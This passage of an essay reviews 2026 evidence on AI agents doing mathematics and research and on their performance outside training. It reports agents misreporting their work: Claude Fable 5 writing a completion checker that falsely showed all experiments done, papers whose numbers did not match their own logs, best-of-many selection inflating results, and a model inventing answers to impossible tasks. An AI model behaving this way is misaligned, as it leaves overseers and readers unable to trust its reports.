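4. The new program joins the database with its score. The database keeps some unusual programs as well as the best ones, so that the search does not settle on one approach too early.

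The language model's weights stay the same throughout, and the database holds everything the system has learned about the problem.

This loop can improve a program much more than the same number of separate attempts. Suppose one proposal in 100 improves a program by 1%. Among 10,000 separate attempts to improve the original program, about 100 succeed, but each makes it only 1% better. If every attempt starts from the best program so far, the 100 improvements multiply, and the final program is about 2.7 times as good as the original (1.01^100). Real searches slow down as improvements become harder to find.

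AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way of multiplying matrices, the grids of numbers that engineers and machine learning researchers often use. The school method for two 4-by-4 matrices takes 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4-by-4 matrix is also a 2-by-2 matrix of smaller blocks, so applying Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7, or 49, multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48, using complex numbers.

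Saving one multiplication is useful because the method also works when each entry is a block of numbers. Some older methods for 4-by-4 matrices use 48 or fewer multiplications, but they assume that a × b equals b × a, which is not generally true for blocks. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix can be split into a 4-by-4 grid of blocks, and each block split again in the same way, six times in all. The new method therefore needs (48/49)^6 times as many multiplications as Strassen's, or about 12% fewer. It may not run faster in practice, because it also needs additions.

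AlphaEvolve found the formula indirectly, by changing how a standard numerical search for such formulas chose its starting points, measured its errors and took its steps. Each version of the search was scored by how few multiplications its formulas needed. Anyone can verify the formula by multiplying it out, and other mathematicians soon found a version that does not need complex numbers.

People chose the problem, put it in a form that a numerical search could handle and wrote the scorer. Google DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of them and beat it in about 20%. Answers to these problems can improve by degrees, as when shapes are packed more tightly. The loop needs this property because it has no partial progress to build on if every failed proof scores zero.

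### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematicians can check proofs with a program called Lean. Someone writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and Lean verifies each step.

The mathematician Terence Tao complained in a 2026 lecture that AI companies announce their successes and not their failures, so nobody can calculate a success rate. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, measures one on problems from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left many hundreds of unsolved questions. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 that were still open in August 2026, for their interest and difficulty. Five AI models had a budget of $300 per problem to prove or disprove each one in Lean, with no human guidance. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the others solved none.

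Astra cost about $10,000 per solved problem if it spent its whole budget. A model as able as Astra would have a 13% chance of solving none of the 68 problems, so each other model's score of zero is weak evidence that it is worse. Astra's score understates how often AI can solve Erdős problems in general, because Bloom chose hard ones and AI systems had already solved several others.

In January 2026, a Google DeepMind team ran an agent based on its Gemini model on 700 Erdős problems listed as open. The agent wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, and an automated check picked out the promising ones. Mathematicians graded 200 of these and found 137 fundamentally wrong. Another 50 were technically correct but answered a question that Erdős had evidently not meant to ask. The remaining 13, about 2% of the original 700, correctly answered the intended question, but eight of those problems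 already had solutions in the literature. The team concluded that the 13 had stayed open because of obscurity rather than difficulty.

In August, OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had solved ten better-known problems. According to Mint's *OpenAI's unreleased Astra AI solves 10 maths problems researchers couldn't crack*, the system generated the mathematical arguments, and OpenAI's researchers helped prepare the manuscripts and the Lean proofs. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes the company's estimate that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would cost about $2,000.

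That is $200 a problem, against roughly $10,000 in FrontierMath Erdős. Much of the difference could come from what each figure counts. OpenAI's Noam Brown said that the company had tried other major problems without success, and the $2,000 appears to cover only the ten that worked. Counted the same way, Astra's cost in FrontierMath Erdős would have been at most $300 a problem. Two older models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, have since proved one of the ten results in ordinary chats, according to a report that thezvi also quotes. The task may have been easier for them because whoever asked already knew that the question had an answer.

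*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes two further results from swarms, large groups of agents working on one problem. The first concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which has been open since 1859 and holds that certain points of a function, its nontrivial zeros, all lie on one line. An Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased Claude model to attempt it and left every mathematical choice to the model. Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but it proved that more than 66% of the zeros lie on the line. The best earlier result, from 2020, was about 42%. Claude generated more than 600 initial ideas, coordinated about sixty other agents and wrote about 31 million tokens of mathematics. Mathematicians then condensed the argument, and reviewers looked for gaps. The evidence for this result is unusually good, because a Lean proof exists and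 a later proof by a different method gives the same figure.

OpenAI's claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, is bigger and less settled. In September the company announced that about ten thousand agents, working for 88 hours (a century of agent time in total), had produced a proof that a smooth outside force can make some quantity in a solution become infinite in a finite time. The Lean version took another 17 hours. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an outside estimate that a customer would have paid several million to about ten million dollars for the run, while OpenAI's own computing cost may have been near one million.

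Whether solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations always stay smooth is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars. Most people take the problem to mean the version without an outside force. OpenAI's proof does not address that version, and the company has said it will not claim the prize.

The extent of the human contribution is disputed. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked for about a year with Claude and with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. They extended an existing line of research to prove similar breakdowns in two related systems of equations, and posted Lean-verified proofs the day before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster says OpenAI began its run after hearing of their progress. OpenAI says it investigated and ruled out any influence from his Codex prompts.

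Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but mathematicians have to judge whether that statement means the same as the claim in ordinary language. For Navier–Stokes, that judgment was part of an independent review of a 166-page report, and the review was still unfinished in late September. The first two outside papers on the construction assumed the proof was correct. A counterexample can be far easier to verify. In July, Alpöge presented one to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem about when a set of polynomial formulas can be reversed, and said he had found it with Claude Fable 5. Anyone with standard algebra software can test such a counterexample by calculation.

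On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the model behind the Navier–Stokes claim. Many come with Lean proofs, and according to The Next Web, OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. A mathematician reviewing one manuscript a week would need about 14 years to review them all. Even if every manuscript is correct, calculating the model's success rate would require knowing how many problems it attempted.

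Gusev and Bernal Neira met the same difficulty on a smaller scale. They gave swarms of ordinary coding agents a topic, tools and an instruction to keep making progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had written notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in what they checked, but estimated that a full review would take them months. They describe much of the output as the incremental work that makes up most of science, and do not claim that all of it is new.

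### Computational research without a checker

Most research has no equivalent of Lean. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, to propose follow-up studies to their own papers that nobody had yet published. The 15 tasks covered subjects such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and all could be done on a computer. Nine agents received the original paper with its code and data, the direction to pursue and all the requirements for the new paper. They had internet access, no time limit and up to five rounds to review and improve their work.

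None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, which covered, for example, whether the paper matched its own code and logs.

| Agent | Papers that passed the integrity check | Papers with everything the task required | Individual research conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 1 | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 15 | 0 | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 | 0 | 80% |
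| Six other agents | 0 of 90 | 0 | 44% to 71% |

The grading was strict, because a paper failed if it missed a single condition. A paper with 30 conditions and an independent 84% chance of meeting each one would meet all of them about 0.5% of the time. Many of the failures were about documentation, with 128 papers having inadequate files or records, for instance because the agent had not saved a plan before running its tests. Another 83 papers missed the scientific targets, and the other 52 failed for different reasons.

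*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers back to the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in those files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. These integrity failures look more like carelessness than invention, though a reader who relies on the numbers is misled either way. GPT-6 Astra was also the official judge of the papers, including its own. A second AI judge, from another company, passed twice as many papers in a sample of 30 but ranked the companies' agents in the same order.

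Lee and colleagues studied the records of 64 runs to see what had gone wrong. In 58 of them, the agent accepted the results of its own checks too easily. Claude Fable 5, for example, left four planned experiments out of the program that launched them. It then wrote a completion checker that used the launcher's list, and the checker reported that all 41 experiments were complete. In 34 runs, the agent detected that it had missed an objective and wrote up the shortfall instead of trying something else. An agent's longer runs scored no better than its shorter ones, so giving it more time did not obviously help.

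*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kirgis et al., 2026) found similar habits. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 received the research questions from two unpublished machine learning papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The original papers' authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed directions that the reviewers found impressive, but quickly dropped them because of results from low-quality or synthetic data. Sutton thinks imitators lose good ideas in this way, but these agents lost them even though they could run experiments.

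Both runs ended with more than half of the budget for model use unspent, and neither agent fundamentally changed its approach after the first day. There were only two cases, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. But the agents' automated reviews had already raised many of the same objections, and the agents had responded mainly by adding caveats.

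Organising the agents differently can help. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) tested Station, a simulated research community in which six agents choose their own directions, run experiments and read one another's papers. A supervising agent makes each agent commit to a direction for a fixed period, and every 50 turns the agents stop to consider whether a human researcher would find the work important. Du and Chung gave Station the main question and experimental materials from three recent conference papers, withheld the findings and turned off web access. They then counted how many of each paper's roughly ten findings the agents rediscovered. Two rival systems had the same questions and experiment time.

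| Subject of the original paper | Station | Rival systems |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a game-playing network makes plans | 75.8% | 6.1% to 19.2% |
| Simple structure in a language model's outputs | 70.4% | 32.4% to 37.0% |
| How a network with memory represents time | 41.9% | 0% to 11.1% |

The paper on planning appeared at a 2025 conference, so the models may have been trained on it. But the other systems used the same models and recovered at most 19% of its findings, so memorization cannot explain most of Station's advantage. When Du and Chung removed the supervisor and the pauses for reflection, Station's score on this task fell to 57.9%, still well above the other systems' scores.

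The test is easier than open-ended research in one respect, because people had already chosen questions that led to successful papers. The score also counts what the agents found without penalising false claims. The agents tended to miss the deeper explanations, such as the finding that the game-playing network plans in both directions. Better evidence that Station can find something new comes from two questions with no paper to reproduce, where some of the agents' findings closely matched results published after the models' training data ended.

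### When agents choose their own questions

The largest experiment gave agents more freedom to choose what to study. Between 19 August and 12 November 2026, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, mostly experiments on small language models. According to *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), people set the general directions and budgets, and the agents devised the hypotheses and experiments. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than human research but introduced far fewer new concepts.

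Two AI judges compared 202 of the studies with similar preprints by people, without knowing who had written which. They gave these average scores out of 10:

| Quality | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

Maier (2026) reports in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* that the agents' overall advantage came entirely from one laboratory with a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. The judges also read only the text. The same study gave 21 configurations of text-only AI judges a basic test, using papers with their words scrambled, and all of them failed. The scores are therefore weak evidence either way.

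The difference was much larger in a second comparison, between 125 agent studies of continual learning (teaching a network new things without erasing old ones) and 166 human papers on the subject from major conferences. Ninety per cent of the human papers introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, measure or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agent studies. A fix that beat the strongest existing method appeared in 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agent studies.

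This comparison favours people, because conference reviewers had already rejected the weaker human papers, while nobody had filtered the agents' work. But selection probably cannot explain the whole gap. If only 20% of the papers people submitted had a new concept, and conferences accepted a quarter of all submissions, such papers would make up only 80% of those accepted even if reviewers accepted every one of them.

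The agents often picked familiar topics and small variations on existing tests. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) reports similar results from a smaller trial, in which a coding agent chose its own questions and wrote five papers. AI reviewers judged the papers good enough or borderline for a workshop, and rated their novelty and generality low. The one or two sentences that set the research area strongly influenced the kind of research the agent produced, so some of the lack of novelty may come from the instructions.

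Some researchers think agents' ideas are better than their execution. Jeff Clune, who worked on a system called the AI Scientist, told Scientific American that some of its ideas seemed truly creative but that its papers were "okay but not great". Their faults included invented references and duplicated figures.

### Laboratory work

A physical experiment can refute a hypothesis much as Lean can reject a proof, but it takes longer, costs more and its result is more open to dispute. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot laboratory that King and his colleagues built in the 2000s to study yeast genes. Adam stored competing hypotheses as logical statements and chose experiments to distinguish between them. Its robots carried out the experiments, and its software revised the probability of each hypothesis. King calls it the first machine to discover new scientific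 knowledge through such cycles. Adam was not a language model, and people had decided in advance what kinds of hypothesis it could consider.

King also argues that science suits AI because "nature is honest". Experiments can be noisy or hard to interpret, but yeast does not try to fool the experimenter. In contrast, customers of Anthropic's office shop tried to persuade the shop's AI agent to give them discounts.

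Recent systems use language models to run much less restricted experiments. In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026), agents worked with a physical quantum system and compared their predictions with measurements of it. They changed how they collected data but did not relax their standard for accepting a result, even when predictions agreed with measurements. By contrast, many of the agents in *Into the Unknown* settled for weak checks. A single investigation is not enough to tell whether the physical measurements explain this difference.

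People still play a large part in some of this work, so crediting the results to a single agent would be misleading. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) examined every message in three experiments on tiny structured particles at an X-ray facility. People set the objectives and revised them along the way. Between 59% and 68% of error corrections involved more than one participant, whether human or agent, and about half of all decisions drew on another participant's input.

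Sometimes the outside contribution is harder to trace. According to Reuters, Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, in The New York Times, reports that a group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. An experiment can establish whether the enzymes do what Anthropic says, but not where the idea came from. The idea would count as a new strategy, in the sense that the first view denies, only if it came from Claude.

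### Recombination in human and machine discovery

People who hold the first view can argue that even the best of these results recombine known methods. AlphaEvolve's matrix result fits this description, because its changes to the search program resemble techniques that machine learning engineers already used, but the combination led to a formula that nobody had found in the 56 years since Strassen's.

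Adamczewski and Bloom explain that Tao distinguishes solutions by how much they depend on earlier work. At one extreme, the model reproduces a solution already in the literature. Closer to the other extreme, it applies or recombines known results in ways that can amount to legitimate mathematical research. It is often hard to tell where a solution falls, and the eight Erdős solutions that turned up in old papers are a reason for caution about the rest.

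Many human discoveries are recombinations too. In 1986 Don Swanson noticed that some papers linked fish oil to blood thickness and others linked blood thickness to Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. King reports that no publication had linked fish oil directly to the syndrome, so Swanson's hypothesis was new even though all its parts had been published. Einstein likewise took the geometry of curved space from nineteenth-century mathematicians. A recombination can therefore be a new strategy if no earlier work contained the whole plan.

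Compared with agents, people may more often turn an answer into a concept that others can use. In the study of 936 agents, some agents and people asked the same question about continual learning, but only the people developed the answer into a general method or benchmark. King says that nobody has worked out how a machine can invent concepts its designers did not specify.

The agents' incentives may also have contributed. Their community gave negative results the same credit as positive ones, and only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. Equal credit helps prevent exaggeration, but it gives agents little extra reward for inventing a method, whereas conferences tend to reward papers that introduce one.

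### Whether the checker or the subject explains the gap

The success of AI in mathematics cannot by itself show that the field's excellent checkers are responsible, because mathematics is unusual in other ways too. Its problems are self-contained, most of the relevant knowledge is written down, and developers train their models heavily on mathematics. The Erdős problems may be a special case even within the field. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that mathematicians are examining what makes these problems unique.

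Comparing strong and weak checkers within one subject is more informative than comparing them across subjects. Google DeepMind's agent worked on Erdős problems with only an automated check of its prose proofs, and most of the solutions that mathematicians graded were wrong. The proof checker Lean would have rejected invalid proofs, but it would have accepted a valid proof of the wrong statement.

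One of the 35 laboratories in the November study founded a journal with AI referees. Maier reports that when the referees read only a paper's text, they caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, so their objections barely distinguished flawed drafts from corrected ones. An editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the papers' data. The subject was the same, but running the code could establish which criticisms were right. Scripts testing major criticisms overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and those testing minor ones did so in 24 of 120.

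An imperfect checker can also mislead an agent. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe another 2026 test in which agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result on each dataset. Little of the apparent improvement remained after the testers corrected for this selection. If identical models' scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the best of 20 will on average be about 1.9 points above their true level, so an agent that keeps the highest score will report an improvement that is due to chance.

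Checkers thus explain much of the difference in reliability, but less about which problems agents can solve. In FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra had a perfect checker for the form of its proofs and still failed on 66 of 68 problems. The agent has to find a good proof before Lean can accept it, and whether it finds one depends on the model, the difficulty of the problem and how much computation the agent can use.

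Who chooses the question also matters. Erdős and other mathematicians had posed most of the famous problems that AI solved in 2026, and people chose what AlphaEvolve should improve. The agents in the November study had to find their own questions within broad topics, which could explain part of their low score for new concepts even if checkers and subject made no difference. An agent running a shop faces a similar difficulty, because its accounts measure profit but do not show what to try next.

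## Performance outside the training distribution

An agent with a good plan may still have to carry it out in circumstances that its training did not cover. This happens often with open-ended goals. An agent running a growing business, for example, has to deal with new products, towns and disputes. How far such an agent gets depends on how much its performance drops in unfamiliar situations, and on whether that drop is smaller in newer models.

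### What a low error rate guarantees

Developers measure a model's error on examples they kept out of training. Suppose a model gets 1% of 10,000 such examples wrong. If those examples are a random sample from the training distribution, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that the model's error on that distribution is at most 1% + √(ln 20/20,000), or about 2.2%.

The guarantee does not extend to another distribution. The error in use can be as high as the training error multiplied by the largest ratio Q(x)/P(x), where Q(x) is a situation's share of use and P(x) is its share of training. For example, refunds in foreign currency might make up 1 in 1,000 training examples but 1 in 10 requests at an airport shop. The ratio is 100, so an error of 1% in training allows an error of up to 100% in use. The model could get every such refund wrong while adding only 0.1 percentage points to its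 training error.

Models usually do much better than this worst case, but training error is not enough to predict when they will. Many rules fit the same training examples but give different predictions elsewhere. For example, a shop's records from days between 5 and 25 degrees might fit the rule that ice cream sales rise with temperature. The records would be equally consistent with sales that rise at first but collapse above 35 degrees because people stay indoors. The network's design and training method determine which rule it learns.

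*Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson et al., 2025) argues that the field has neglected this problem because its theory usually assumes that training and use have the same distribution. The paper borrows the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, which people can express as probabilities, and uncertainty about things nobody has thought of. Developers collect the problems they can anticipate, train one system on them and hope that it copes with the rest. Evolution instead tries many kinds of organism and keeps those that survive. European zebra mussels, for instance, spread rapidly through North America's Great Lakes, which were very different from the environments they had evolved in.

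The comparison overstates how well evolution prepares species for new environments, because most species that people carry to a new continent die out there, and biologists notice the ones that thrive. A shop owner with only one agent can't rely on a process in which most candidates fail. But the argument is right that training for anticipated cases has a real weakness, since success on them may encourage people to trust an agent with cases nobody anticipated.

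It is also hard to establish that a situation is unfamiliar to a model trained on most public text. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents*, define generalisation relative to the fine-tuning data. For example, an agent fine-tuned only on one airline's website should be able to book tickets on another's. Researchers can check what the fine-tuning data contained, but the pretraining data may include detailed information about the second airline. Searching the pretraining data for exact matches, where developers allow it, would miss paraphrases and closely related text. Researchers have therefore tried to create unfamiliar situations.

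### Puzzles built to be new

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, kept the test puzzles for its first two benchmarks secret. It now believes that developers' models still learned to solve them by practising on similar puzzles, "either incidentally or intentionally". A model can generate puzzles in the same style, solve them, discard the wrong answers and train on the rest, millions of times. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, given grids of plain numbers, described 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC puzzles use those colours for those numbers, but the prompt had not mentioned ARC or any colours.

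The foundation set up a small games studio to make ARC-AGI-3. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. The player gets no instructions and must work out both the rules and the goal. The games use only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, gravity and other creatures with intentions, and avoid letters, numbers and cultural symbols. The designers checked that two games were different enough by testing whether one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. The 110 secret games use mostly different mechanics from the 25 public ones, so practice on the public games should help less than it did with the earlier puzzles.

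The score measures how quickly a player learns. If a typical successful person finishes a level in h moves and the AI takes a moves, the AI scores (h/a)² for that level, with h/a capped at 1.15. Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, an AI that finished only the first three, in twice as many moves as a person, would score 25% on each of them. Those levels carry (1 + 2 + 3)/15 of the weight, so its score for the game would be 10%. An AI that finished every level in five times as many moves as a person would score only 4%.

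A low score therefore doesn't mean that a model solved almost nothing. Similarly, the foundation's claim that people can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the 55 secret games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8%. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects each model to the games. With another harness, it scored 99.9%.

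The two harnesses differ in what they retain between moves. The standard one keeps only the notes a model writes for itself and discards its private reasoning after every move. The other, called the Provider Adapter, preserves that reasoning and condenses the history when it grows too long, as OpenAI's own products do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued for these settings in July. They raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text it generated to about a sixth. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own test of Astra then showed a large effect too.

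Memory mattered more than reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to none, compared with 62.7% with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. TNW also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as many reports did, because the figures come from different harnesses. The fair comparison is between 0.5% in March and 62.7% in September. Some of the failures in March were probably memory failures, in which case the March score understates how well the models of that time could handle new situations.

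With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, so it did not win by trying everything. The baseline excluded people who never finished the level. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer moves than machines even after machines could finish the games. Astra kept notes on objects, rules and plans in a compact notation it invented for each game. In another test, where it could run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, added programs for combat and moving patrols, and used another to check its predictions against what happened. This is the kind of on-the-spot recombination that Chollet had said plain pretrained models could not do.

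Astra's best run cost about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that it was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests models on unfamiliar games. The gain over its predecessor is 0.1 percentage points if that figure comes from the Provider Adapter, but more than 37 points if it comes from the standard harness. OpenAI says the new model answered 62.5% of the questions in a test on real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts, so a model with a perfect score on unfamiliar games can still be unreliable at ordinary office work.

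The rise also doesn't show how much practice on similar games helped Astra. The public games had been available for months, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what Astra trained on. The foundation had already seen scaffolding that researchers built around three public games raise Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of a fourth game but leave it at 0% on a fifth. Such narrow preparation is unlikely to explain Astra's success, because the secret games had different mechanics, but broad practice at working out the rules of small grid games could. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the open-ended world.

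### Familiar jobs with one thing changed

Most unfamiliar situations at work are familiar jobs in which something has changed. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied such situations with agents that complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. They had GPT-5.5 solve each task, then looked for a condition its solution depended on, such as permission to save files in a certain folder. They changed the computer so that this condition no longer held, but kept the instructions and grading the same, so the agents had to discover the change themselves. They used a changed task only if the old solution failed and GPT-5.5 could still find a new one.

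Seven models attempted 345 pairs of original and changed tasks, five times each. The table gives success rates for some of the models on the easiest and hardest of the three sets.

| Model | Easiest set, original | Easiest set, changed | Hardest set, original | Hardest set, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 88.8% | 79.7% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 73.8% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 66.0% | 54.0% |
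| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 75.9% | 46.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 28.0% | 13.3% |
| Average of all seven | 84.1% | 53.4% | 56.2% | 39.8% |

Every model did worse on the changed tasks, and scores on the original tasks predicted the size of the drop poorly. On the easiest set, GPT-5.4-mini scored higher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks but 12 points lower on the changed ones. The best models lost about 20% of their successes, and the weakest lost more than 60%. This suggests that the drop can shrink, but Singh and colleagues did not follow one family of models over time or test GPT-6 Astra.

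Some of the drop in performance comes from extra work rather than unfamiliarity, since an agent has to work around a locked folder even if it knows about it. To measure this, Singh and colleagues told the agents exactly what had changed, but not how to deal with it. On the easiest set, this recovered 72% of the lost performance on average, so most of the difficulty there was in discovering and understanding the change.

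Agents usually noticed that something was wrong. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognised the change in about 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 77.5% of attempts and Grok-4.20 in 47.1%. The weaker models more often repeated what had just failed. More reasoning helped some models, raising GPT-5.4-mini's score on the changed tasks from 41.5% to 61.9%, but Kimi-2.6 did best at a medium reasoning setting.

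The average fall in performance depends on which changes the researchers chose, so it doesn't predict what a business would experience. GPT-5.5 also had an advantage, since the researchers changed only tasks it had solved at least once. A bigger gap in the evidence is that no people attempted the tasks. A programmer would also fail some of them, and without a human failure rate, the results can't show whether agents adapt worse than people.

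Singh and colleagues then tried to remove this weakness by training Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Ordinary reinforcement learning on 8,000 tasks raised its success rate on the original tasks from 36.3% to 56.9%, but on the changed tasks only from 7.1% to 11.1%. When the researchers replaced half the training set with changed versions of tasks, success on new changed tasks rose to between 27.6% and 29.5%, with no loss on the original ones. Success on the new changed tasks reached 37.9% when they also trained the model to label each action as, for example, inspecting, diagnosing or revising.

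These gains are large, but the same automated process produced the changes in both training and the test, so changes of that kind were no longer outside the training distribution. On a second benchmark, paired training on original and changed tasks raised success on changed tasks from 2.7% to 5.0%, which is still very low.

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test, called OpenAgent, on another small model, Qwen2.5-7B. They trained it to use tools for looking up places and doing calculations until it succeeded at these tasks almost every time. One version learned by imitating correct examples and another by reinforcement learning. They then changed the tools, for example by giving some of them meaningless names, or by making a calculation multiply by 0.1 instead of 0.5 and updating its description.

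The model trained by imitation relied heavily on tools' names and often continued its plan as if a failed step had worked. The model trained by reinforcement learning relied more on descriptions and error messages. Both did much worse when the tools had to be used in the opposite order, even though the instructions gave the new order. When a task became impossible, the imitation-trained model ignored the fatal error, while the other typically acknowledged it and then made up an answer. Lv and colleagues think this is because every problem in its training had a solution, so it was never rewarded for giving up.

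They also retrained the imitator with three kinds of disturbance added to its examples. The first three columns of figures show the change in its accuracy, in percentage points, compared with normal tasks. The last column shows how often it correctly refused impossible tasks.

| Examples added in training | Familiar tool now forbidden | Told to switch tools | Order of tools reversed | Refused impossible tasks |
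|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2% |
| Unexpected feedback | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7% |
| Impossible tasks | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2% |
| Reworded tool descriptions | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1% |
| All three | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6% |

Most of the improvement was in the situation that resembled the added examples. Training on impossible tasks taught the model to refuse them but did little else, and neither of the other additions taught it to refuse. The one clear exception was training on reworded descriptions, which also reduced the drop in performance from reversing the order of the tools by more than half, presumably because the model had learned to read the descriptions instead of relying on habit. Some lessons therefore carry over to a different kind of change, at least in a small model with simple tasks.

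### Right predictions from the wrong model

A system can also predict well for the wrong reasons, and ordinary tests won't reveal this. In the 2025 paper *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on simulated orbits until it could accurately predict the next positions of planets, including those in our solar system. They wanted to know whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation, under which the force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them.

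Vafa and colleagues gave the network a little extra training to predict the forces on the planets. A network that already represented the orbits in Newton's terms should have learned this easily, but its predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a simple formula that matched the predictions, they got a nonsensical one, and a different one for each sample of solar systems. The network seemed to have learned many local rules of thumb. General-purpose language models, whose training data certainly covered Newton's law, also failed to apply it when given orbits and some of the forces and asked for the rest.

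The network did not need to represent forces, because a planet's past positions are enough to continue its ellipse. In early 2026, Ziming Liu and colleagues reported that a similar network did develop a representation of Newtonian forces after they changed its training. One important change was to limit its input to the most recent positions, so that it could not fit a whole ellipse. The failure is therefore not inevitable in a neural network, but the researchers already knew the right answer when they chose the change that fixed it.

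An agent that predicts well from past patterns can fail when conditions change if it doesn't represent what causes those patterns. For example, an agent might forecast a shop's sales well from last year's pattern without representing that many customers come from the bus stop outside. Its forecasts would be as good as those of an agent that did represent this until the bus stop moved, when only the second agent could anticipate the drop in sales.

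### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

The Go program KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself and is much stronger than any person. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it. This attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned from what made KataGo lose. After training with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength. Human amateurs could still beat the attacker.

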